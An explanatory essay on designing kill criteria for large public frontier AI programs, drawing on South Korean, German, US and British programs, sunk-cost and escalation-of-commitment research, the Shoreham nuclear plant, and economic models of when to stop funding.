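# How to design credible kill criteria for large public AI research programs

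## What are kill criteria, and which public AI programs could use them?

A kill criterion is a condition written in advance that, if met, ends a program or a defined part of it. Medical researchers use such rules to halt drug trials. Governments now have reason to consider them for frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because they have begun to fund its development directly. On 2 December 2026, South Korea's parliament passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for the chips, data and talent to start work on one such model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). Programs of this size soon acquire staff, suppliers and political sponsors who want them to continue. These people will disagree about what the results mean, and a condition agreed beforehand leaves less room for that disagreement.

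Several more familiar devices resemble a kill criterion but serve a different purpose. A milestone is a result that a program plans to reach by some point, and missing it has no consequence unless someone has attached one. The performance target in South Korea's earlier AI effort, a competition to build a national model, has worked as a milestone. The government launched the competition in June 2025 with the aim of matching at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that officials have since acknowledged that rapid advances abroad changed the competition, yet the ministry still plans to pick two finalists in February 2027.

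A pause stops the work but keeps the program's staff and budget line in place, and everyone expects the work to restart. A pause can therefore end a program only if the rules also limit how long it may last. A sunset date closes a program on a set day, whether or not it has succeeded, unless the legislature renews it.

An ordinary budget cut requires no condition set in advance. In *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, DeLeon (1982) sorted the reasons for ending public programs into cost, inefficiency and political ideology. He judged ideology the most important, though he also thought formal evaluation was increasingly critical to such decisions. If he was right, sound programs can benefit from kill criteria too. A new government can still cut a program it dislikes, but if the program has met its published criteria, the government will find it much harder to present the cut as a judgment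 on performance.

### The parts of a criterion

A complete kill criterion specifies a measure, a threshold, a date, a measurer, a decider, a default and a waiver rule. The default is what happens to the program if nobody makes a decision. A waiver is a formal decision to continue a program that has met the condition for ending it.

In a hypothetical program, a ministry pays a national laboratory to build a language model and releases the money in tranches, each paid only after the laboratory passes a review. Under the ministry's rule, the national measurement institute will test the laboratory's best model on 30 June 2028, using questions the laboratory has never seen. If the model scores less than 80 percent of the best freely downloadable model's score, the minister must end the program. If the minister makes no decision within 60 days, the remaining tranches lapse. The minister may waive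 the rule once, for at most six months, and must publish the reasons.

Remove any one part and the laboratory can keep its funding after a bad result:

| Part | In the invented rule | If the ministry leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Score on unseen test questions | The laboratory reports whichever test flatters its model |
| Threshold | 80 percent of the best downloadable model's score | Officials call 60 percent encouraging and pay the next tranche |
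| Date | 30 June 2028 | The training run that counts is always the next one |
| Measurer | The measurement institute | The laboratory grades itself |
| Decider | The minister | Every office agrees the score is poor, and each waits for another to act |
| Default | Funding lapses after 60 days | The minister signs nothing and the payments continue |
| Waiver rule | One waiver, six months, published reasons | The minister grants an extension every summer and explains none of them |

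The poor score in this example is the trigger, the measurable event that activates the rule. A trigger can end a program outright, or it can start a termination review, which has the power to end funding, not just comment on progress. A review is useful when the measure might be faulty, for example because the test questions leaked. It also gives the program's defenders another chance to argue, so the default matters a great deal, since it determines the outcome if the argument is never settled.

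Who sets a threshold, and when, can matter as much as its value. In October 2026, a South Korean official said the ministry was consulting the competing firms as it worked out the criteria for the third and last round of its competition (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The firms know the technology, and the ministry wanted to fix faults that critics had found in the previous round. But the contestants were helping to shape the test a few months before it would eliminate one of them, which creates a risk of reviewer capture, where reviewers' judgment shifts towards the interests of those they review.

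Even a complete kill criterion has little effect if it isn't credible. It is credible when the people running the program expect the funder to apply it even when that is difficult, such as when staff have been hired, a minister is publicly associated with the project, and a rival country's model is in the news. If they expect a waiver, they will plan on getting one. Economists use the term "soft budget constraint" for a spending limit that the recipient similarly expects the funder to relax when the money runs out.

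Public statements reinforce these expectations. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October 2026 that failure of the new frontier program could seriously affect the national economy, and that he would look for the best way to make sure it succeeded (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). An executive deciding how carefully to spend the program's money could reasonably take this as a hint that more will come, although any minister defending a budget might say the same, and it hardly proves that he would refuse to stop the program.

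Researchers also have to expect the program to continue if they meet the threshold. If they suspect that the funder will close it regardless, they have little reason to aim for the threshold, and the best of them will leave early.

### Progress, safety and continued need

Kill criteria for an AI program fall into three types. A progress criterion, like the score in the invented rule, tests whether the program is achieving its goals. A safety criterion is met if the model shows a dangerous ability or its developers cannot produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A continued-need criterion tests whether the original reason for the program still holds, given developments outside it.

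A laboratory whose model improves every quarter will pass each progress test, but the same improvement may bring the model closer to its safety threshold. A funder who writes only progress criteria therefore has no rule for stopping a program whose model becomes capable enough to be unsafe. Safety criteria alone would also miss a program whose model is safe but too weak to justify the money spent on it.

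Continued need is the family of criteria that funders most easily forget, and South Korea is debating it with a project already under way. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, said in Lee's report that companies and public bodies would probably choose a successful frontier model over the national model from the older competition, and he wondered whether the older project needed to continue. The government replies that the two projects serve different needs. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the government has also shifted the older project towards models for particular industries. That may well be a sensible use of the technology the teams have built, but continued need is hard to test when the funder can change the need halfway through.

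Thresholds are also hard to choose in AI. In Lee's report, Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." A fixed score becomes outdated within months. A threshold relative to the world's best model stays current, but a team can then fail because a foreign company made unusually fast progress.

Any threshold will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. A false kill stops a program worth continuing, and a false continuation keeps one going that should have stopped. If the ministry raised the invented rule's threshold from 80 to 95 percent, it would catch more failing laboratories, but also the occasional one that started late and was catching up fast. For a progress criterion, a false continuation mostly wastes money and skilled people's time. For a safety criterion, the consequences could be far worse. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues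 in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that losing control of AI systems more powerful than people would be irreversible. She recommends that staff report worrying abilities at a level well below the one that would halt work, so that leaders have time to act before they are forced to decide.

### The programs

South Korea runs the largest of the competitions. Its national model project began with five teams, of which LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain. The original plan promised each of the two finalists 1,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, throughout 2027. The separate frontier program, due to start in March 2027, is much larger. Nam put the planned public investment at 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), of which 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newest processors and 0.8 trillion would buy training data. Participating companies must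 add private money, and 서 reported a total of 16 trillion won, 11 trillion of it private.

The state will take shares in the venture this time instead of giving grants, so that the public can benefit from any returns. Ownership complicates ending the funding, because the government would also be writing down its own stake. According to 안, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung named China's best open models as a realistic target, but the threshold was not settled. He told reporters in October that the ministry was still asking experts what level of achievement would persuade the public that the money had been well spent.

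Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is running a staged €125 million contest to found new frontier AI laboratories. In July 2026 it picked ten teams from five European countries, which began work that month (SPRIND, 2026). Each team receives up to €3 million in the first stage, and up to six then advance to receive up to €8 million each. At most three reach the final stage, where each receives up to €15.5 million, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. SPRIND says the contest lasts 24 months and that a jury of outside experts reviews the results after every stage and helps it choose which teams advance. SPRIND hopes each winner will then raise €1 billion from outside investors.

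Contests like the Korean and German ones have a built-in way to end funding for a team, but this does not give them a way to end the program. Ranking produces a best team even when every team performs poorly, so a funder that wants the option of choosing nobody also needs an absolute threshold.

The US Genesis Mission is a mission program, organized around national goals in energy, science and security. It links the Department of Energy's national laboratories with companies and universities and is building a shared platform of supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. The department's page *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists more than $800 million in partner commitments, announced in July 2026, and an open models initiative that followed in August. Because the work is spread over so many partners, kill criteria would be easier to write for its separate parts than for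 the whole mission.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a standing research agency that Parliament created in 2022 with an initial budget of £800 million. Its program directors fund risky research. One of its programs, the £59 million Safeguarded AI, aims to develop mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely. An agency like this expects many projects to fail, but it has difficulty telling a bold project that needs another year from one whose researchers have run out of ideas.

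### The proposed American project

The largest program that could use kill criteria is still a proposal without a budget. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's report, according to MeriTalk. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, calculate that the wartime atomic bomb project and the Apollo moon program each cost about 0.4 percent of American output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. South Korea's planned public investment is less than 4 percent of that.

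Chessen and Martell want the United States to lead in AGI but think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model. They argue that a secret military program would feed public suspicion, and cite nuclear power, which lost the public's trust despite only 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because they attribute that distrust to fear of radiation as well as the association with weapons. They also argue that AGI would be useful across the economy, so a country gains most by spreading it widely, and that a race to build giant projects would favor China, which has plans for 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. They propose an open, civilian program modeled on Apollo that would also pay for education, safety research, energy supply and diplomacy.

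Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, object to the race itself. They compare a US national project with continued private development under light regulation. They rate only the risk of misuse as lower under the national project, because a central authority could impose safeguards and keep the technology from spreading. They rate the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as higher under the project, and the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. They would prefer governments to build the means to halt frontier development everywhere. These ratings are judgments by researchers who expect disaster by default, and a reader who thinks AI is easier to control will rate the project less harshly. Regardless of the ratings, one research question they leave open is how such a project could recognize that its strategy had become too dangerous.

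Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the project should exist. She asks that its leaders keep the option of abandoning the race if evidence shows they cannot build AGI safely, and that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions. The Commission's wording would make it hard to abandon the race, because a program meant to beat a rival is needed for as long as the rival keeps going, and stopping it on safety grounds looks like surrender. She responds that uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone, wherever it was built.

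The choice between the two historical models also affects how easily a failing program can be stopped. The Manhattan Project had one aim, so anyone with access could tell whether it was succeeding, but secrecy kept almost everyone out. An open program modeled on Apollo would let outsiders see when it missed a threshold, but it would have so many aims that its managers could nearly always point to one that was going well.

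Wrongly ending a project and wrongly continuing it are both more serious mistakes when research is centralized. SPRIND can drop four teams and still have six at work. But Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a government project might take over so much computing power that it effectively banned frontier training elsewhere in the country. Ending that project by mistake would halt the entire national effort, and if it were wrongly continued, there would be no domestic competitor to expose the mistake.

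## Why do people and agencies keep funding failing projects?

A funder deciding whether to pay for another year of a program should compare that year's cost with its likely benefits. Money already spent is a sunk cost and should be left out of the comparison, because no later decision can recover it. People often count it anyway, and some put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. If this tendency is strong, an agency needs binding rules set before funding begins, but the same rules could do harm if the tendency is weak or if people stop too early as often as too late.

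### The founding experiments

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked about 240 business students to play a finance executive at a company with falling profits. One group chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, then saw figures for the next five years. For some of these students, the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and for the rest the reverse was true. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. A second group made only this later decision, after reading that someone else had made the first.

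Students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it far more research money than students who had inherited the choice. A large payment alone would prove little, since a division in trouble may well need research money more than a healthy one. Staw attributed the difference between the groups to self-justification: students who cut off a division they had picked would be admitting that their first decision was a mistake.

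Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied how much had already been spent on a project. They asked students to imagine running an airline company with a $10 million project to build a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90 percent complete, another firm starts selling a faster, more economical plane that radar cannot detect either. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10 percent of the money. Other students read that an employee had just proposed the plane and that the company could spend its last $1 million on it. Only 10 of 60 would spend the money.

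The second group may have thought that $1 million would buy a poor plane, so Arkes and Blumer raised the price to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. The two situations still differ in future cost as well as past spending, because $1 million more buys a $10 million plane in the first, while the company must pay the full $10 million in the second. An economist could therefore defend a few of those 41 students, although a plane that nobody wants is a bad purchase even at $1 million. The project would have scored 90 percent on a measure of technical progress, so only a continued-need criterion would have identified it as failing.

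A field experiment with theater tickets comes closer to isolating the effect of sunk cost. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theater were randomly assigned to pay the full $15, $13 or $8. Their tickets were for the same plays, so the price they had paid should not have affected how often they went. In the first half of the season, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly. The sample was small and the statistical test lenient, but the buyers had spent real money. The effect of the price seems to have worn off within months.

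Arkes and Blumer also report that economics courses do not reduce the sunk cost effect, though their evidence for this is weaker. They asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, one costing $100 and a more enjoyable one costing $50. In an economics class that had just covered sunk costs, 20 of 61 students chose the $100 trip, about the same share as among students who had never studied economics. But when other students imagined winning a trip in a radio contest and paying nothing, about half still chose the more expensive one. Answers to the ski trip question may therefore partly reflect a belief that expensive trips are better.

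Spending also seems to affect how people judge a project's chances. Students who had already put money into the radar-proof plane gave it a 41 percent chance of financial success, while those who had not gave it 34 percent. The gap is modest, but it is in the same direction as the difference in their spending decisions. A review that relies on the program's own forecasts will probably be somewhat too optimistic for the same reason.

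Arkes and Blumer explain the effect with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, in which each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss equals the square root of its size in millions. A funder who has spent $81 million with no result feels 9 units of pain. Another $19 million would finish the project. If it then fails, the loss is $100 million but the pain rises only to 10. If it succeeds, it returns $100 million and the pain disappears. With a chance of success *p*, continuing brings an expected 10(1 − *p*) units of pain and stopping brings 9, so the funder continues whenever *p* is above 10 percent. A funder who counted only future money would continue only if *p* were above 19 percent, because the $19 million buys a chance at $100 million. When *p* is between 10 and 19 percent, the first funder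 continues despite an expected loss on the further $19 million.

Arkes and Blumer think people keep investing in failing projects because they dislike looking wasteful. They asked 89 students which of two identical TV dinners they would eat if they had to throw one away. One had cost $5 and the other $3. Most students had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 dinner.

### How well the findings have held up

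*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman et al., 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people commit more to a failing project when they have already spent more money or time on it. A review depends on what researchers chose to publish, so direct repetitions of the original experiments are a useful check.

Attempts to replicate Staw's result have had mixed outcomes. Singer and Singer (1986) recreated his key condition, in which the person who made the first choice learns that it went badly. Their participants either cut the failing division's money or split the funds about equally. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), repeated the whole design with 365 Polish speakers, who gave more to the division that was doing well, regardless of who had made the first decision. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation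 of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave the task to a language model instead of people.

Staw had asked the responsible students to write a short justification of their first choice. Białek and colleagues dropped this step in the Polish version because it could affect memory as well as commitment, but writing a justification may also be what makes people stick to a decision. The change may matter for governments, because a minister who has defended a program in parliament has justified it far more thoroughly than the students did.

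Responsibility is probably one cause among several. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and found that responsibility and bad results both increased escalation, but that escalation could occur without them. The sunk-cost effect is also unstable. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed the usual effect in written scenarios and the reverse in a task where they made actual choices. Questionnaires therefore may not reliably predict an agency's behavior.

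### How organizations get stuck: the Shoreham plant

Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross came to think that individual psychology explained only part of the problem. An organization that runs a large project hires people whose jobs depend on it and makes promises to suppliers and political allies. It may come to see the project as part of its identity. People also soften bad news as they pass it up the hierarchy, since nobody wants to deliver it. A new director with no personal stake in the original decision would still face these pressures.

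Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied these pressures at the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York. Shoreham was a project of the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a regulated utility with shareholders, not a government program. But it needed public approval at each stage, and the state government eventually ended it.

LILCO announced the plant in April 1966 with an estimated cost of $75 million, according to News 12's *Power of the people*. Nuclear power looked safe and modern, and the company ordered the plant in 1967. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* reported that the estimate had reached $271 million for an 820-megawatt plant when LILCO applied for a construction license. The forecast had more than tripled before construction started, and stopping then would have cost little compared with what came later.

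Public hearings opened in September 1970, and opponents prolonged them. Construction started in 1973 and local protests in 1976, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *U.S. anti-nuclear activists and community members force closure of Shoreham*. *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis, 2018) retells LILCO's explanation of the rising cost: new safety rules forced engineers to tear out finished parts, which often disturbed other finished parts; inflation reached 10.3 percent a year; and interest on the construction loans made up more than a third of the total cost. LILCO could not yet recover that interest from customers. This probably gave the company a strong reason to finish, because abandoning the plant would leave it with the debt and no electricity to sell.

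In 1983 the crankshaft of one of the backup diesel generators broke. LILCO declared the plant complete in 1985 and ran it at 5 percent power, but it never entered commercial service. In 1989 the company agreed with New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, to close it, and a state authority took it over and dismantled it. The state comptroller put the construction cost at about $5.6 billion, some 75 times the first estimate, though inflation accounts for part of the difference.

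Ross and Staw found that the case supported a model in which the causes of escalation change over time. *Dynamics of Escalation of Commitment* describes economic reasons dominating at first and behavioral ones gradually taking over. LILCO had a reasonable business case in 1966. By the 1980s it had a nearly finished plant, large debts and a public quarrel with its neighbors. It eventually left the project through a negotiated deal with the state, not because an executive looked at the figures and decided to stop.

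Davis, who writes for the American Nuclear Society, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He blames the plant's opponents and changing regulations, and regrets that a finished plant never got the chance to steady the region's electricity costs. His view is partisan, but he has a point about the final decision to close the plant. By 1985 nearly all of the $5.6 billion was a sunk cost. If the plant was safe, the decision should have depended on whether its electricity was worth more than the cost of running it. By that test, closure might have been a false kill, even if the project had been a mistake in 1970.

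A funder can therefore make a series of defensible decisions to continue and still spend far too much overall, because each payment brings completion closer and makes the next payment look more worthwhile. Some promoters have understood this. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed. Once the steel and concrete were in the ground, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us." At Shoreham, a kill criterion based on forecast total cost would have had the most effect before construction began.

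Public agencies can do the same on a smaller scale. In 1992 California's Department of Social Services started a three-year project to build a statewide child-support computer system under a $75.5 million contract. By 1995 the system was unfinished and its estimated cost had risen to $260 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*. The size of the overrun does not prove escalation, because the department may have set the first figure too low or its contractor may have faced a soft budget constraint.

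### Stopping too early, and continuing for good reasons

Money that people have spent and cannot recover can also make them quit too early. Chip Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, proposed that people set a mental budget for a purpose and track their spending against it. In his experiments, people who had gone over the budget often refused to spend more, even when the next dollar would have brought back more than a dollar.

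Heath's result suggests that triggers based on cost can end programs that are worth finishing. Suppose an agency budgets €100 million for a laboratory, which spends it all and then needs another €10 million to complete a model worth €40 million. Ending the program because it went over budget would throw away €30 million. The overrun still matters, because a laboratory that misjudged its original budget may also be misjudging the €10 million. It would therefore be a better trigger for a termination review than for an automatic stop.

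*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon, 2010) argues that a rational person should often take past spending into account. Past spending carries information about the chance of success, quitting can damage a reputation for finishing things, and someone who has used up most of their money or time may be unable to start anything else.

Past failures can be a reason to continue or to stop, depending on the project. Suppose two laboratories have each spent £80 million without a result. One has a list of 100 equally likely designs, exactly one of which works, and has ruled out 80. Its next test has a 1 in 20 chance of success, up from 1 in 100 at the start, so its failures are a reason to continue. The other has tried a single idea 80 times, and each failure makes it less likely that the idea will ever work. Northcraft and Wolf made a similar argument in 1984 about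 experimental tasks that trap people in a series of small losses, and Arkes and Blumer accept part of it. For example, a passenger who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting, since the bus is probably closer.

Each of these reasons concerns the future, and a program's managers can write it down for reviewers to check. If they say that past failures have narrowed the search, they can list what they have ruled out and what remains. Weaker arguments fail this test. In 1981, when Congress was reviewing funding for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a very expensive canal, Senator Sasser argued that ending it so late would waste the funds already invested. His argument, as Arkes and Blumer quote it, contains no estimate of what the finished canal would be worth.

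### Testing the remedies

In a 1987 article for managers, Staw and Ross recommended several ways to reduce escalation. An organization could have one person start a project and another decide whether to continue it. It could make failure less threatening by telling a competent manager that the original decision was reasonable at the time. And it could reward honest reports as much as good results.

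Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the first two ideas in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, using 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. They worked with the firm's management to build a scenario resembling a decision its staff actually faced. A division has set aside $100,000 to win a sale and has spent $60,000 when the customer begins to favor a competitor. The manager can stop, or risk the remaining $40,000 for a 20 percent chance of earning back the whole $100,000. The expected return on the $40,000 is $20,000, so a manager who ignored the money already spent would stop.

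Half the employees read that they had authorized the spending themselves, and half that a predecessor had. Within each half, some read that the decision had shown good judgment and others that it had shown poor judgment and might look like a disaster. The numbers who chose to continue were:

| | Praised for good judgment | Criticized for poor judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Made the first decision | 21 of 31 | 9 of 29 |
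| Inherited the decision | 11 of 28 | 15 of 30 |

Overall, 30 of the 60 people responsible for the first decision continued, as did 26 of the 58 who inherited it, so a new decision-maker hardly helped on average. Reassurance seems to have backfired, since the people most determined to continue were those who had made the first decision and were told it was a good one. Barton and colleagues suggest keeping the original managers and giving them blunt feedback. But the experiment also described the options differently to the two groups, as money to save or money to lose, so the wording may have caused some of the difference. Blunt feedback could also make managers expect blame, which would give them a reason to hide bad results. Barton and colleagues did not test whether rewarding honesty would prevent that.

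*Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) reported an experiment in which people committed less money to a losing course when they had set minimum targets beforehand, when failure threatened them less, or when they expected others to judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. The last finding is in doubt because Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) followed the original procedure for this kind of accountability as closely as they could and did not get the same result. They then strengthened the accountability in a second experiment, and FORRT, which catalogs replications, lists the whole attempt as a failure. The replication attempt leaves open the result on minimum targets, the technique most like a kill criterion.

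In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin studied managers who had to decide whether to withdraw a new product that was selling badly. Many kept it on the market. This commitment weakened when the managers had accepted a stopping rule before the launch, or when a new manager made the later decision. The first result is encouraging for anyone drafting kill criteria. The second conflicts with what Barton and colleagues found at the engineering firm, and Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) later got mixed results when they tested changing who is responsible.

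Handing the decision to someone new may help less than hoped, because people also honor other people's sunk costs. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes an experiment in which participants persisted more when a partner had put in the effort, and when they believed the partner could see their decision. A new program director who has met the staff and heard how hard they worked is in a similar position. A director who works elsewhere and sees only the results might find it easier to stop the program.

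An agency using this evidence should therefore put more weight on fixing a rule before the first payment than on replacing the decision-maker. Such a rule helped in both studies that tested one, though neither test was large enough to be conclusive. An agency can easily do both, provided the new decision-maker receives the rule along with the job and had no part in the project's earlier successes.

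### From experiments to agencies

In most of this research, people read a short scenario and make one choice. Meyer (2012), in *Early termination of failing projects*, notes that the experiments usually describe a simple project at a single moment, while real managers work on a project for years. Those years could make a failing project easier or harder to stop, because repeated bad results give an agency more chances to notice the failure but also more past decisions to defend.

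Officials also spend other people's money, which may weaken the effect of past spending on their decisions but probably doesn't remove it. Arkes and Blumer tested something close to this by rewriting the story of the radar-proof plane so that the student judged another company's decision. The share who would finish the plane fell from 85 percent to 64 percent. Most of the effect remained, since only 5 percent would finish it when there had been no earlier spending.

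Agencies are probably biased in the same direction, though the experiments give little idea of how strongly. Shoreham suggests that staff, debts and political promises could make the bias larger than a questionnaire can measure. It could also be smaller in a program with frequent reviews and published results, where officials would have to explain in public why they were continuing. But officials, unlike participants in an experiment, can often postpone a stopping date when they reach it, and the laboratory that needs the money will offer reasons to do so.

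## When should a program be stopped, and why do sensible stopping rules get broken?

A funder should continue a program only if its expected benefit is larger than the cost still to come. If *p* is the chance that the program succeeds, *V* the value of success and *C* the money needed to finish, this means continuing only if *pV* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*V*. Past spending does not appear in the formula, so following the rule avoids the error that the sunk-cost experiments tested for. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) gives this as the right rule for a project that the funder can review only once.

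A progress criterion tests whether *p*, the probability of success, is still high enough. A continued-need criterion tests whether *V*, the value of success, is still high enough. *V* should count only what the program adds to what the country could get anyway, so it falls when a foreign company releases a good model for free. A safety criterion needs an extra term for possible harm.

### How much one missed milestone should matter

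Take a hypothetical national AI program. Success would be worth $10 billion and finishing will cost another $2 billion, so the threshold for *p* is 0.2. Reviewers put the chance of success at 0.3, and the work goes ahead. The program then reaches a milestone that 80 percent of doomed programs miss. Sound programs run into trouble too, and 30 percent of them also miss it. Out of 100 such programs, the results would be:

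| | Miss the milestone | Pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed if finished (30 programs) | 9 | 21 |
| Would fail (70 programs) | 56 | 14 |
| Chance of success after the result | 9 of 65, about 0.14 | 21 of 35, or 0.6 |

A miss takes *p* below the threshold, so the funder should stop, because another $2 billion would buy an expected benefit of only $1.4 billion. After a pass, the expected benefit is $6 billion, so the funder should continue.

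Stopping after every miss would save $112 billion on the 56 doomed programs. It would also end 9 of the 30 sound programs, losing $8 billion on each (the value of success minus the cost of finishing), or $72 billion in all, so the funder would come out $40 billion ahead. If success were worth $20 billion, the same miss would not justify stopping, because a 0.14 chance of success would be worth $2.8 billion, more than the $2 billion cost of finishing. A program's backers therefore have a reason to exaggerate the value of success once the results look poor, and the funder should write down its own estimate before the milestone.

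The rates at which healthy and failing programs would miss a milestone are harder to estimate, because few governments have run comparable programs. A government can still ask anyone who proposes a milestone how often a healthy program would miss it. If healthy and failing programs would miss it about equally often, the result doesn't help distinguish them and should not trigger anything.

### Why nobody believes a late threat

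If the same milestone comes when only $1 billion remains to be spent, the threshold drops to 0.1. A miss still lowers *p* to 0.14, but that is now high enough to continue, because spending the last $1 billion brings an expected benefit of $1.4 billion. A minister who promised to stop after a miss would then serve the public better by breaking the promise, so the rule can be broken without anyone being irrational or corrupt. In this example, a miss justifies stopping only while more than about $1.4 billion remains unspent.

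The laboratory's managers can do the same calculation when they sign the contract. They know that missing a target late in the program will not end their funding, so they have reason to schedule the difficult tests late. They also have reason to order the chips and sign the leases early, much as nuclear promoters hurried to get plants under construction.

This is one cause of the soft budget constraint. The economist János Kornai described the problem in socialist economies, where firms expected the state to cover their losses and so paid little attention to profit. Most explanations were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender who cares only about profit can also end up covering a firm's losses.

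In their model, a good project takes one period and a poor one takes two, and each period costs the same amount. Applicants know which kind they have, but the lender finds out only after paying for the first period. Suppose each period costs $1 billion and a poor project returns $1.5 billion when it is finished. Funding it from start to finish loses $0.5 billion. But once the lender has spent the first billion, spending another brings back $1.5 billion, so the lender continues. Applicants with poor projects foresee this and apply. If they believed the lender would stop, they would not apply, because in the model an applicant whose project is cut short ends up worse off than one who never applied.

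The main benefit of firm limits is that they discourage weak proposals before a program starts. This makes them hard to defend politically, because people can see the nearly finished laboratory that a strict minister has closed but can't count the bad proposals that were never submitted.

The threat of termination also fails to deter applicants who would be better off even if their project were terminated, as Dewatripont and Maskin note. Some AI researchers may well be in that position, because a year with thousands of advanced chips would be worth having whatever happened afterwards. A funder could ask applicants to put in their own money, so that they would lose something if the project were stopped.

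Dewatripont and Maskin found that splitting the money between lenders can make a threat to stop funding credible. If the first bank has nothing left to lend, the applicant must persuade a second bank, which cannot see how carefully the first one supervised the project. Because the first bank will have to share the return, it supervises less. This makes the project worth less, so refinancing may no longer be profitable, which is what makes the threat credible. A government usually lacks this constraint because it can always find more money. If it also counts the benefits to the people running the project, it will refinance even more readily than a bank would. SPRIND's contest is closer to the two-bank arrangement because its winners are supposed to turn to outside investors next.

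Hard limits can also discourage slow but valuable work. When Dewatripont and Maskin added a third kind of project to their model, slow but very profitable, they found that capable applicants might avoid it and choose something quick and modest, because they could not count on money for the second period. A public research agency exists partly to pay for slow work that private investors avoid, so this is a serious objection to stopping every program that runs late. The agency can reduce the harm by agreeing on a longer schedule at the start. An applicant who says at the start that the work will take six years gives the funder different information from one who promises three and then asks for six.

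A funder with many programs has another reason to enforce its stopping rules, because waiving one can encourage doomed programs to apply. In the example with $1 billion remaining, waiving the rule gains about $0.4 billion in expected value. If the waiver leads even one more doomed program to apply and the funder spends $2 billion on it, the waiver loses money overall. A ministry with a single flagship program lacks this reason to enforce its rule, so it probably needs one that it cannot easily waive.

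### When it pays to wait for more information

The basic rule assumes the funder decides only once. A funder who can stop later may be right to start a program that fails the rule. In Roberts and Weitzman's example, an oil company may sensibly pay for a cheap seismic test at a site it expects to be unprofitable, because it will build the rig only if the test goes well. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value".

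A bolder AI program might have only a 15 percent chance of success. Finishing it would again cost $2 billion, and success would be worth $10 billion, so the expected benefit of $1.5 billion would be less than the cost. But the funder could first spend $0.3 billion on a pilot that ends with the milestone described above. About 27 percent of such programs would pass, and those would have a 38 percent chance of success. After the cost of finishing the programs that pass, the average gain would be about $0.5 billion per program piloted, which is more than the pilot costs.

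That calculation holds only if the funder stops after a miss. If the laboratory gets its $2 billion regardless, the funder spends $2.3 billion for an expected benefit of $1.5 billion, which turns an expected gain of $0.2 billion into an expected loss of $0.8 billion. Credible kill criteria therefore let an agency fund projects that are less likely to succeed, although people often think of such criteria as limiting ambitious research.

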